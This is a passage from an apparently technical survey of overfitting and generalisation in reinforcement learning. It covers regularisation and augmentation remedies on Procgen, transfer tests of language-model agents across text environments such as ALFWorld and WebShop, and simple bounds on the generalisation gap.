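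Later work has answered part of this. Jiang, who contributed to the slides, later showed that changing only the exploration rule can create or remove a failure in a tabular grid. The critic experiments isolate another part of the learning process. Both come close to the slides' standard of changing the generalisation gap by editing one thing at a time.

There is still no general account of which cause will dominate in a given game, or of how several causes combine. For example, agents trained on ten of the plain mazes used by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues may have explored too little, learned to recognise layouts in order to predict values, or carried over too little of what they learned from one state to another. None of the studies above manipulated all three causes in the same game, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes to a game's generalisation gap.

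The following table lists what to change to test for each cause. The results are predictions that assume everything else stays the same. Because causes can act together, a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others.

| Suspected cause | Manipulation | Expected result if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Observational overfitting | Change the scenery, with the layout and physics fixed | Return falls although the right actions haven't changed |
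| Replay of an action sequence | Add sticky actions; separately, blank the screen | Return falls with sticky actions but not with a blank screen |
| Overfitting to dynamics | Change mass, strength or friction, with the same form of observation | Return falls on new physics, and less so after training on more varied physics |
| Too few starting states | Train on more starts in the same environment | Return from new starts rises |
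| Narrow exploration | Change only the exploration rule used in training | Training return stays similar, and return from rarely visited states rises |
| Level-specific values | Separate the policy and value networks, or give only the critic the level's index | Return on new levels rises with the policy's input unchanged |
| Weak generalisation from TD learning | Replace bootstrapped targets with complete returns on the same data | Interference increases and the gap shrinks |
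| A cue that is reliable throughout training | Separate the cue from the reward, for example by moving the coin | No gap on fresh draws, but the agent follows the cue and misses the reward |

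## What the remedies reveal about the causes

Each method for narrowing the generalisation gap changes some part of training, so its effect is evidence about why agents overfit. Interpreting that evidence requires the returns on both training and new levels.

### Penalties, dropout and batch normalisation

Cobbe and colleagues tested standard supervised-learning methods on CoinRun, training agents with the IMPALA-CNN network on 500 levels. Without these methods, the agent solved 99.2% of its training levels and 80.3% of new ones.

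An L2 penalty favours small weights by adding the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability at every training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. Batch normalisation rescales the signals in each layer using their mean and spread over the current batch of frames, so the same frame produces slightly different signals in different batches. This variation adds noise to training.

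The L2 penalty worked best with a constant of $10^{-4}$, and dropout with a probability of 0.1. Both noticeably narrowed the generalisation gap, dropout less so. Batch normalisation significantly improved performance on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues describe the benefit of the penalty and dropout only as a smaller gap, so it is unclear how much of it came from better play on new levels.

Regularisation can also help value-based agents. In a 2018 study cited by Cobbe and colleagues, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used different modes of Atari games to measure how well DQN generalises, and found that both an L2 penalty and dropout helped. A new mode is a variant of the game, so this test measures the effects of overfitting and distribution shift together, but the result suggests that the benefit isn't specific to PPO or to generated levels.

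The two-weight example from the start shows why these results say little about what the agents had overfitted to. There, $w_1$ was the weight on the distance to the pit and $w_2$ the weight on the brightness of the sky. With an L2 penalty, the loss on the only training level is

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

which is smallest at $w_1 = w_2 = 2/(2+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, both weights are about 0.95. On a level with a dark sky, $x_2 = -1$, the two terms cancel and the character falls into the pit. The penalty rules out a policy that relies on brightness alone, but it applies equally to the useful weight and the useless one. Dropping the inputs at random with probability $p$, and scaling up the survivors to compensate, has the same average effect as a penalty with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$.

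Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and altered images gave only slightly better test scores than the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods may address similar underlying causes. If each had removed a separate cause, the combined gain would probably have been larger. But the gains could also overlap because the methods restrain the network in a general way, whatever it had overfitted to.

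### Random actions during training

Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these methods. In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at some time steps. Rewarding the policy for staying random gave a similar improvement. Both kinds of agent learned more slowly, so the researchers trained them for 512 million steps instead of 256 million.

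Random actions make it harder to replay a memorised sequence, which may partly explain why they help. But the overfitted maze agents mostly coped with sticky actions, so memorised behaviour can tolerate some noise. Random actions also push the agent off its usual route, which gives it practice in places it would otherwise never visit. They also weaken the correlation between a timer and progress, because each delay makes the agent reach the pit a little later.

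One could test the second explanation by recording the positions that the random actions led to, then training a new agent from those positions without random actions. If it generalised just as well, the wider range of positions would be enough to explain the gain. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining added randomness with the other methods and didn't know why.

### Changing the picture

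Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that shouldn't change the right action. Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each CoinRun frame with random colours, and their agents played better on new levels. Augmentation can target a cause more precisely than a weight penalty, because the experimenter chooses what to alter. In the two-weight example, adding a copy of the training level with a dark sky forces the brightness weight to zero.

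Applying this idea to PPO is less simple than it looks. In 2020, Laskin and colleagues introduced RAD, which alters the stored frames before each update. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this biases the policy gradient. The problem lies in PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities. If $s$ is the original frame and $f(s)$ the altered one, RAD computes this ratio as

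$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The agent chose its action after seeing $s$, but the numerator is the probability of choosing that action after seeing $f(s)$. Before the first update, the old and new policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1 for every action. Suppose the agent jumps with probability 0.5 in the original frame but only 0.1 in a recoloured copy, and otherwise waits. The ratio is then 0.2 for jumping and 1.8 for waiting. If jumping has an advantage of +1 and waiting −1, the average of ratio times advantage should be $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0$, but RAD's is $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 1.8 = -0.8$.

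Clipping can add to the problem. Suppose instead that jumping is the bad action and waiting is the good one. Both ratios already lie outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, each on the side where the objective is flat. The agent learns nothing from this frame, even though it still jumps half the time when it sees the original picture.

Raileanu and colleagues corrected this with a method called DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic). It computes the PPO objective from the original frames only, and uses the altered ones in two additional terms:

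$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\Big(\text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid f(s))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2\Big).$$

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are equal and about 0.51 in the jumping example. The other term measures how much the value estimates differ, and $\alpha_r$ sets the strength of both terms. Together they form a consistency loss, which penalises the network for responding differently to the two versions of a frame.

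In the two-weight example, the squared difference between the outputs for a bright and a dark sky is $\big[(w_1 + w_2) - (w_1 - w_2)\big]^2 = 4w_2^2$. Adding this term to the loss penalises only the brightness weight, which the L2 penalty couldn't do. But the experimenter has to know which changes to the picture leave the correct action the same. Flipping the picture left to right also flips the correct direction, so a consistency loss between the original and flipped pictures would teach the agent to ignore a difference that matters.

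### What augmentation did to both returns

Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 easy levels in each of Procgen's sixteen games. They tried eight alterations, including crops, rotations and colour changes. The table shows the average return as a percentage of plain PPO's on the same kind of levels.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
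| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| The same, with only the policy term | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| The same, with only the value term | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| DrAC, crops in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, alterations picked at random | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen automatically during training | 118.9 | 139.7 |

None of these methods sacrificed training return to do better on new levels. RAD raised return by 9% on training levels and 31% on new ones, so most of its benefit came from better generalisation. Adding the consistency loss raised return by a further 10.5 points on training levels but only 6.8 on new ones. The correction therefore seems to have improved learning in general, as one would expect if RAD's flawed objective had been impairing it.

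Choosing the best alteration for each game after seeing the results could exaggerate the benefit. But in the last row, the program used the agent's recent returns to choose an alteration before each update, and the agents did just as well, which is reassuring. Picking alterations at random gave almost no improvement, so varying the pictures is evidently not enough, and the kind of variation matters.

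Random cropping alone produced most of the improvement. It adds a 12-pixel border to the frame and then cuts out a window of the original size at a random position. This shifts the picture by up to 12 pixels in each direction without changing its colours or textures, so most of the gain didn't require making the scenery look different.

Raileanu and colleagues also report that their agents' policies and internal representations depended less on the background theme. This supports observational overfitting as part of the explanation. The gain from the value term suggests that value learning contributes too, at least when the policy and value estimate share layers. That would fit Raileanu and Fergus's later argument for using separate policy and value networks.

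### Moving features inside the network

Bertoin and Rachelson shift features within the network instead of altering the image. A convolutional layer turns a picture into a stack of smaller grids, called feature maps, each recording where one kind of feature appears. During training, their method, CLOP (channel-consistent local permutations), goes through the positions in the last set of feature maps in random order and, with a fixed probability, swaps each with a direct neighbour. It makes the same swap in every map, so the features of an object stay together.

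The table shows how this changed returns in seven of the sixteen games, after training for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels. The CLOP training returns were calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new | CLOP, training | CLOP, new | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigfish | 18.1 | 4.3 | 26.8 | 19.2 | −44% |
| starpilot | 44.7 | 36.1 | 45.6 | 40.9 | −45% |
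| climber | 10.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 7.4 | −44% |
| leaper | 7.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 9.2 | +17% |
| caveflyer | 7.8 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.0 | −30% |
| ninja | 9.6 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 5.8 | −29% |
| plunder | 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 | −50% |

Return on new levels rose in thirteen of the sixteen games and fell in the last three shown here. Plunder had the largest relative reduction in the gap, but its agents got worse on both training and new levels. In leaper, the gap grew slightly while return on new levels rose by 41%. Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that training had not converged in the three games that got worse. A longer run could check this.

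CLOP also improved ordinary image classifiers. A network trained on one collection of handwritten digits classified 91.2% of another collection correctly with CLOP and 81.6% without it. Classifiers don't explore or estimate future reward, so CLOP can help without changing how a system does those things. It plausibly improves how agents process images in Procgen too, though it could also affect their exploration.

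Swapping nearby positions in the same way across all feature maps worked better than swapping distant positions or swapping each map independently, though both variants still beat plain PPO. Covering blocks of the original image often made agents worse than the baseline in three hard Procgen games, although a similar alteration had helped in CoinRun. Hiding part of the image may remove scenery in one game and an approaching enemy in another.

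In the same study, saliency maps showed plain PPO agents focusing on small areas of the picture, much as the best CLOP agents did, even though the PPO agents scored lower. A tight focus in saliency maps like those from the Sonic experiments therefore isn't evidence that an agent has learned the right features.

### Discarding what doesn't affect the task

Another approach is to train the representation itself to ignore irrelevant details. Bertoin and Rachelson cite work by Amy Zhang and colleagues that does this with a bisimulation metric, a measure of how differently two states behave. In a common form, the distance between two states under a given policy is

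$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W\big(P_i, P_j\big),$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the expected rewards, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $W$ measures the distance between the distributions of next states $P_i$ and $P_j$, using $d$ itself to compare individual states. Training pushes the network to place two observations as far apart in its representation as this distance says they should be. Two frames that differ only in the colour of the sky have the same rewards and lead to equivalent states, so their distance is zero and the network should represent them identically.

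This targets observational overfitting directly, but it has the same difficulty as value estimates. If two training levels open with the same layout and then diverge, their opening frames lead to different futures, so the distance between them isn't zero. A network that represents this distance correctly may have to encode the background to tell the levels apart.

In practice, too, such an objective doesn't guarantee that the network ignores unfamiliar scenery. In the robot experiments by Luo and colleagues, methods based on these metrics were among those that struggled with new still backgrounds.

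### Newer networks and easier optimisation

Impoola, which Trumpp and colleagues published in 2025, averages each of the IMPALA network's final feature maps into a single number. The usual version flattens the maps into one list, with a separate set of weights for every position. With 32 maps of 8 × 8 positions feeding a layer of 256 units, averaging reduces the number of weights in that connection from 524,288 to 8,192.

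Averaging makes the output less dependent on where a feature appears, but it also removes most of the network's parameters and changes the gradients that reach the earlier layers. A higher score could therefore come from any of these changes. Adding a larger layer after the average would restore the parameters but not the information about position.

In 2026, Keshari tested another change to IMPALA that combines feature maps from several depths of the network. After 25 million steps of starpilot, the modified network had a significantly smaller generalisation gap than the original, but only because its return on the training levels was lower. Return on new levels was practically the same. In heist, the gap fell from 4.47 to 3.41, and about a third of this came from lower training return. Return on new levels rose from about 2.7 to 3.3, which is still close to random play.

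Hyperbolic networks change the geometry of the representation. The volume of a ball grows as a power of its radius in Euclidean space, but exponentially in hyperbolic space. The number of possible futures in a game can also grow exponentially with the number of decisions, so hyperbolic space can represent this branching with less distortion.

*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that agents using hyperbolic representations had often failed because their training was unstable. The Poincaré ball represents all of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball, here of radius 1. A point at distance $\lVert x \rVert$ from the centre has a scaling factor of $2/(1-\lVert x \rVert^2)$, which is about 4.7 at a distance of 0.76, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. As representations grew towards the edge, the gradients became volatile and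 the policy changed more than PPO's clipping is meant to allow.

Their agent, HYPER++, uses another description of hyperbolic space, the hyperboloid, which doesn't have this scaling factor. It also normalises the length of the representation, then applies a learned scale, and it learns values by classifying them into ranges instead of predicting a single number. The table gives normalised scores on new Procgen levels, averaged over the middle half of the results.

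| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| HYPER++ with the hyperboloid | 0.40 |
| HYPER++ with the Poincaré ball | 0.34 |
| Euclidean agent with the other HYPER++ changes | 0.35 |

The hyperboloid and the Poincaré ball describe the same geometry in different coordinates, so the 0.06 difference between their scores must come from optimisation, numerical effects or chance. This difference is slightly larger than the 0.05 advantage of the best hyperbolic agent over the Euclidean one, so these scores don't show that hyperbolic geometry itself improves generalisation.

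Other results also point to optimisation. Without the normalisation and scaling, HYPER++ failed to learn at all. The full method also improved scores on five Atari games, in an experiment that tested learning on the games themselves, not transfer to held-out levels. However, HYPER++ beat an earlier stabilised hyperbolic agent on training levels in eight of sixteen games and on new levels in eleven. This suggests some benefit beyond better training, although these counts don't measure the size of the wins.

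Even ordinary hyperparameter settings can look like remedies. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 9,600 policies in one of two physics simulators and tested them in the other. This measures sensitivity to changed dynamics, since the observations kept the same format. For PPO, the generalisation gap was smaller at higher learning rates and larger at higher discount factors. But Kong and colleagues choose settings only by minimising this gap, and a policy that fails in both simulators would also have a small gap.

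Implementations also differ, so a remedy's apparent benefit can depend heavily on how well the baseline was trained. In the Procgen comparison by Bertoin and Rachelson, plain PPO beats the automatic version of DrAC on new levels in seven of sixteen games, including 36.1 to 30.0 in starpilot. In the original DrAC experiments, the same method beat PPO by about 40% on average.

### Two explanations for the benefit of shifts

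A remedy's success doesn't show which cause of overfitting it acted on, because one change to training can affect several. For example, random crops and feature swapping both improved return on new levels, and both make a policy less dependent on exactly where things appear.

Small random shifts of the image may help by weakening observational overfitting. If an agent uses the position of a cloud to decide when to jump, the shifts make that position less reliable. They may also make layouts harder to memorise. The maze agents that learned random rewards could recognise 1,000 training levels without any scenery, and an agent that recognises a level from the exact positions of its platforms can recall what worked there. Both explanations predict better returns on new Procgen levels, where the scenery and layout change together, so better returns alone don't show which is right.

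To separate them, one could train agents with and without crops on the usual levels, then test both groups on training layouts with unfamiliar backgrounds and on new layouts with familiar backgrounds. This would require modifying Procgen's generator, which produces layouts and backgrounds from the same seed. Comparing agents trained with and without crops on unlimited levels would show whether crops also make the game easier to learn when there is no fixed training set to memorise.

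| How crops help | Training layouts, new backgrounds | New layouts, familiar backgrounds | Agents trained on unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliance on scenery | Large benefit | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| Less memorisation of layouts | Little benefit | Large benefit | Little benefit |
| Easier optimisation | Some benefit | Some benefit | Clear benefit |

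## Transfer tests on language-model agents

Most of the game and robot agents described so far started as untrained networks, so any skill they showed on a new level came from training. A language-model agent starts with a network already trained on a vast amount of text. It may complete some tasks before any reinforcement learning, so further training can fail to raise its score on new tasks or even lower it.

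### How the training works

For these agents, observations and actions are both text. In ALFWorld, for example, which simulates a household, the model reads a description of the room and an instruction such as "put a book in sidetable", writes a command, such as one to open a drawer, and reads the result. The episode ends when the task is complete or the turns run out. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

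Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but doesn't learn a value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage from its return $R_i$ and from the mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the returns in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO then gives everything the model wrote in a successful attempt an advantage of +1.73, and everything it wrote in a failed one an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from, so GRPO needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model, normally the model training started from.

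### What counts as new

Researchers in this area use "environment" to mean a whole simulator such as ALFWorld, and this section does the same. ALFWorld corresponds to the game CoinRun, and each ALFWorld task corresponds to a CoinRun level.

New tasks from the same environment test whether the agent has overfitted to its training tasks. Testing it in a different environment, with other goals and rules, adds a large distribution shift. A third kind of test keeps the task but changes the interface, such as the names of the actions or the wording of the text. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks inside one environment doesn't generally prepare an agent for other environments, because training still optimises return under a single set of rules.

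### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in five. The five were ALFWorld; WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; and BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

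| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
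| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised the 7B model's score by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. For the 3B model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in other environments rose.

Learning transferred much better within an environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

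Training on SearchQA produced the largest gain in another environment, raising the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example episode, the original model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained model wrote a focused query and picked out the relevant results.

Training on BabyAI did the most harm, lowering the 7B model's WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

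### When held-out scores fell

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that, in preliminary runs, scores in other environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They trained for 150 steps, averaged the last four saved versions of each agent, and ran everything three times.

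The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the experiments used two further-trained versions as starting policies. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other was trained on expert demonstrations in SciWorld, mixed with recordings of the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates in per cent for the second policy. Scores in the training environment are the starting scores plus the published gains.

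| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve held-out scores fell. From the other starting policy, four of six fell, and WebShop dropped from 34.4 to about 15 after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban. (The paper is inconsistent about one of these results: a second table puts the ALFWorld-trained agent's WebShop score at 17.8, not 30.5.)

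Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that might limit the loss of performance. They propose the amount of information in each observation, measured in characters, and the difficulty of planning, measured by the average length of an attempt. Training on SciWorld or Sokoban preserved performance best, and both have long observations and long attempts. Realism didn't seem to matter, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle.

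Four environments are too few to establish two such factors, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The planning measure also counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it partly reflects how often the starting policy fails.

They then tested one factor by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in about half of the training attempts. Eleven of fifteen held-out scores rose compared with ordinary training, including the WebShop-trained agent's ALFWorld score, which went from 17.0 to 25.8. But fourteen of the fifteen were still below the starting policy's scores, so the extra text mostly made the declines smaller. It might work like the altered images in Procgen, by giving the agent practice at ignoring irrelevant details. However, one suggested version inserts WebShop pages into ALFWorld, so an agent trained that way would already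 have seen text from a test environment.

Step-by-step reasoning seemed to help too. The ALFWorld-trained agent scored 30.5 in WebShop with written reasoning and 1.0 without it. Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning from both training and testing. They report scores from before training only with reasoning, so it isn't clear how much of the difference arose in training.

### Why the two studies disagree

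Both studies include WebShop and ALFWorld, so one can directly compare their results on the same transfer. Each cell shows the score before and after training in the other environment.

| Starting model | WebShop, after training in ALFWorld | ALFWorld, after training in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Llama after brief WebShop training | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
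| Llama after demonstrations | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The choice of environments therefore can't explain the whole contrast, and the difference in baselines probably explains more of it. Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models, while Liu and colleagues had already taught their model something about several of the test environments, so its scores had further to fall. The original Llama model scored near zero in WebShop, so a final score of 15.2 would be a gain if measured from that baseline.

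Prior training can't explain everything either, because the Llama policy whose ALFWorld score fell from 25.8 to 10.8 had no earlier reinforcement learning in ALFWorld. The studies also used different model families and turn limits. WebShop gave partial credit in Xi and colleagues' experiments but not in Liu and colleagues'.

Training length seems to matter less. Doubling Sokoban training to 300 steps raised the in-domain gain from about 36 points to 68, but changed each held-out score by only about 1 to 3 points, usually downward. Xi and colleagues trained their agents to convergence, and the agents still mostly improved outside their training environments. A decisive test would be to train both model families from both kinds of starting policy in the same software.

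### Forgetting or overfitting

Updates that improve performance in the training environment may damage a skill the model already had. This forgetting can lower held-out scores even if the agent has learned nothing specific to its training tasks. An overfitted agent may still have the skill but fail to use it, because it follows habits that only work in the training environment.

Some of the losses in Llama look like forgetting, and how the model had been prepared for an environment affected how much of its performance there it kept. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 in the policy without demonstrations, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 in the policy with them. The pattern reversed for Sokoban, which wasn't in the demonstrations. After ALFWorld training, the Sokoban score rose from 12.5 to 14.0 in the policy without demonstrations and fell from 14.1 to 9.8 in the policy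 with them.

Xi and colleagues measured retention more directly by training the 7B model in one environment and then in another. Across all 20 ordered pairs of environments, the score in the first fell by an average of 2 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. Skills the model has practised to convergence therefore seem fairly durable, though a skill it picked up in 20 training steps may not be.

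A retention score still doesn't show whether a skill is lost or just unused. The control is to test the model before and after reinforcement learning on the task as worded in training, on the same task reworded, and on a direct question about the knowledge the task requires. If the model has forgotten that knowledge, its answers to the direct question get worse. If it has overfitted to the wording, those answers stay as good as before, but the gains on the original wording don't carry over to the new one. A further check is to restore the original wording without changing the network's parameters, since this can only recover a skill the network still has.

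### Changing only the words

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) ran these checks in ALFWorld for *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They rewrote each of 226 instructions in 29 ways and left the household, the available actions and the condition for success unchanged. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" might become "put a novel in the end table". People who checked a sample of the rewritten instructions judged that 97% kept their meaning.

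The table shows success rates for a 7B Qwen2.5 model before and after training with four algorithms, including the newer methods GiGPO and StraTA. The verbs and sentence structure also vary within each column.

| Training | Original object names | Names with an added description | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| PPO | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| GiGPO | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
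| StraTA | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |

GiGPO added 67 points with the original names but only 8 with synonyms, so most of the gain depended on the exact names. The untrained model's success rate also fell by about four-fifths with synonyms, so reinforcement learning didn't create this weakness.

Forgotten vocabulary doesn't explain this. When Kim and colleagues asked the 7B models to match each synonym to an object from the full list, they chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, and training barely changed that. When a separate program replaced synonyms with the names of objects the agent had seen, GiGPO's success rose from 12.1% to 57.6%. The agent's parameters were unchanged, so it could evidently still do much of the household work.

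The matching question is easier than the household task in one respect, because the model sees every object name at once. In the task, it has to decide whether the book in front of it is the "novel" or whether there is a novel in an unopened drawer. The matching question therefore shows that the model hasn't lost the vocabulary, but it doesn't test whether the model can apply it during a search.

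This is close to observational overfitting, since only the text changes, but the object's name is relevant to the task. In training, the object always has the same name in the instructions as in the household, so matching the words exactly never fails. As with CoinRun's coin, more training examples of the same kind would give the agent no reason to learn anything else.

Training a model to imitate recorded demonstrations can cause similar failures. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed only the names of the actions and kept a description of what each one does. The WebShop score of AgentLM-14B, which was trained on demonstrations, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when synonyms replaced the names and to 3.1 when meaningless symbols did. The score of GPT-3.5, which did not have this training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and to 50.5 with symbols.

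Changing the input format can also lower performance. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), the best 1.5B model trained with GRPO on a board game fell from 73% to 44% when it received the board as a text diagram instead of sentences. That drop alone doesn't show overfitting, because the diagram may be harder to read.

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more robust to some changes in its tools and less robust to others. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested tool-using agents at several points in training. Between steps 40 and 280, their accuracy with the ordinary tools rose from about 54% to 91%. The share of this accuracy that they kept fell from 72% to 67% under one alteration to the tools, but rose from 64% to 82% under another.

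*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) had already described this dependence on wording, which it called "prompt overfitting", and reduced it in small models by adding a training penalty. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) paired each training interface with an altered copy, which improved results on unfamiliar alterations more than training on several interfaces did. Agents can also be sensitive to small changes in the policy itself, an optimisation-landscape problem that *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) tries to reduce during training.

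### More environments

Training on more environments usually improves transfer. *Agent-World* (2026) raised the number of training environments in stages from 0 to 1,978 and tested the agents on four outside benchmarks for tool use. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The biggest improvements came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with smaller ones after that.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, with a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even without diminishing returns. The agents also received supervised fine-tuning on each set, so it is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

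Adding environments often adds training data too, so the two effects need to be separated. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) controls for this by giving every run the same 7,680 training samples, and tests on 30 environments that no run trains in. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on growing collections of environments under an identical set-up and tested them on 50 others. All four improved as the collection grew. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so a shortage of data can't explain the improvement. However, these were reasoning problems, not tasks in which the agent acts over many turns.

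The result agrees with the level-count experiments on Procgen, but the number of environments isn't comparable to the number of levels, because each *Agent-World* environment is a simulator that can contain many tasks.

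## Bounds on the gap and the number of environments needed

Experiments measure the gap for particular agents in particular games. Theorists try to prove a bound, a limit that the gap will almost certainly stay under for any agent that meets certain assumptions. Solving the bound for the number of levels gives a number that is enough to keep the gap below a chosen size, though an agent may need far fewer.

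### From one policy to a whole network

Take a single policy, fixed before anyone draws the training levels, and suppose every return lies between 0 and 1. The policy's average return on $m$ independently drawn levels then differs from its expected return only by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

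For 200 levels and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.087. Halving it takes four times as many levels. (A two-sided version, which also covers training returns that are too low, has $2/\delta$ in place of $1/\delta$ and gives 0.096.)

Training violates this assumption because it uses the levels to choose the policy. Suppose a million policies each complete any given level with probability 0.5, independently of one another. On 200 levels, a typical policy completes about 100, give or take 7. The highest-scoring of the million completes about 134, or 67%. An algorithm that picks this policy has a gap of 0.17, because the policy's success rate on new levels is still 50%.

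To allow for this kind of luck, the inequality has to hold for all $N$ candidate policies at once. If each has at most a $\delta/N$ chance of violating it, the chance that any of them does is at most $\delta$. This replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(N/\delta)$. A network with 600,000 parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has $2^{19{,}200{,}000}$ possible settings. The table shows the results at 95% confidence.

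| Policies to choose from | Limit on the gap with 200 levels | Levels needed for a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.087 | 600 |
| One million | 0.205 | 3,400 |
| Every setting of the network | 182 | 2.7 billion |

The gap can't exceed 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1, so a limit of 182 is uninformative. In practice, a network of about this size, trained on 12,000 CoinRun levels, had a test score within 5% of its training score. Counting policies gives such a loose limit because it treats all settings of the weights alike. Two settings that differ only in the last decimal place count as two policies even if they play identically, and settings that training would never reach count as much as those it is likely to reach.

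The inequality for a single policy still applies to a trained policy tested on fresh levels, because those levels played no part in choosing the policy. With 200 fresh levels, the test score overstates the expected return by more than 0.087 in at most 5% of tests, regardless of the network's size.

### Rademacher complexity

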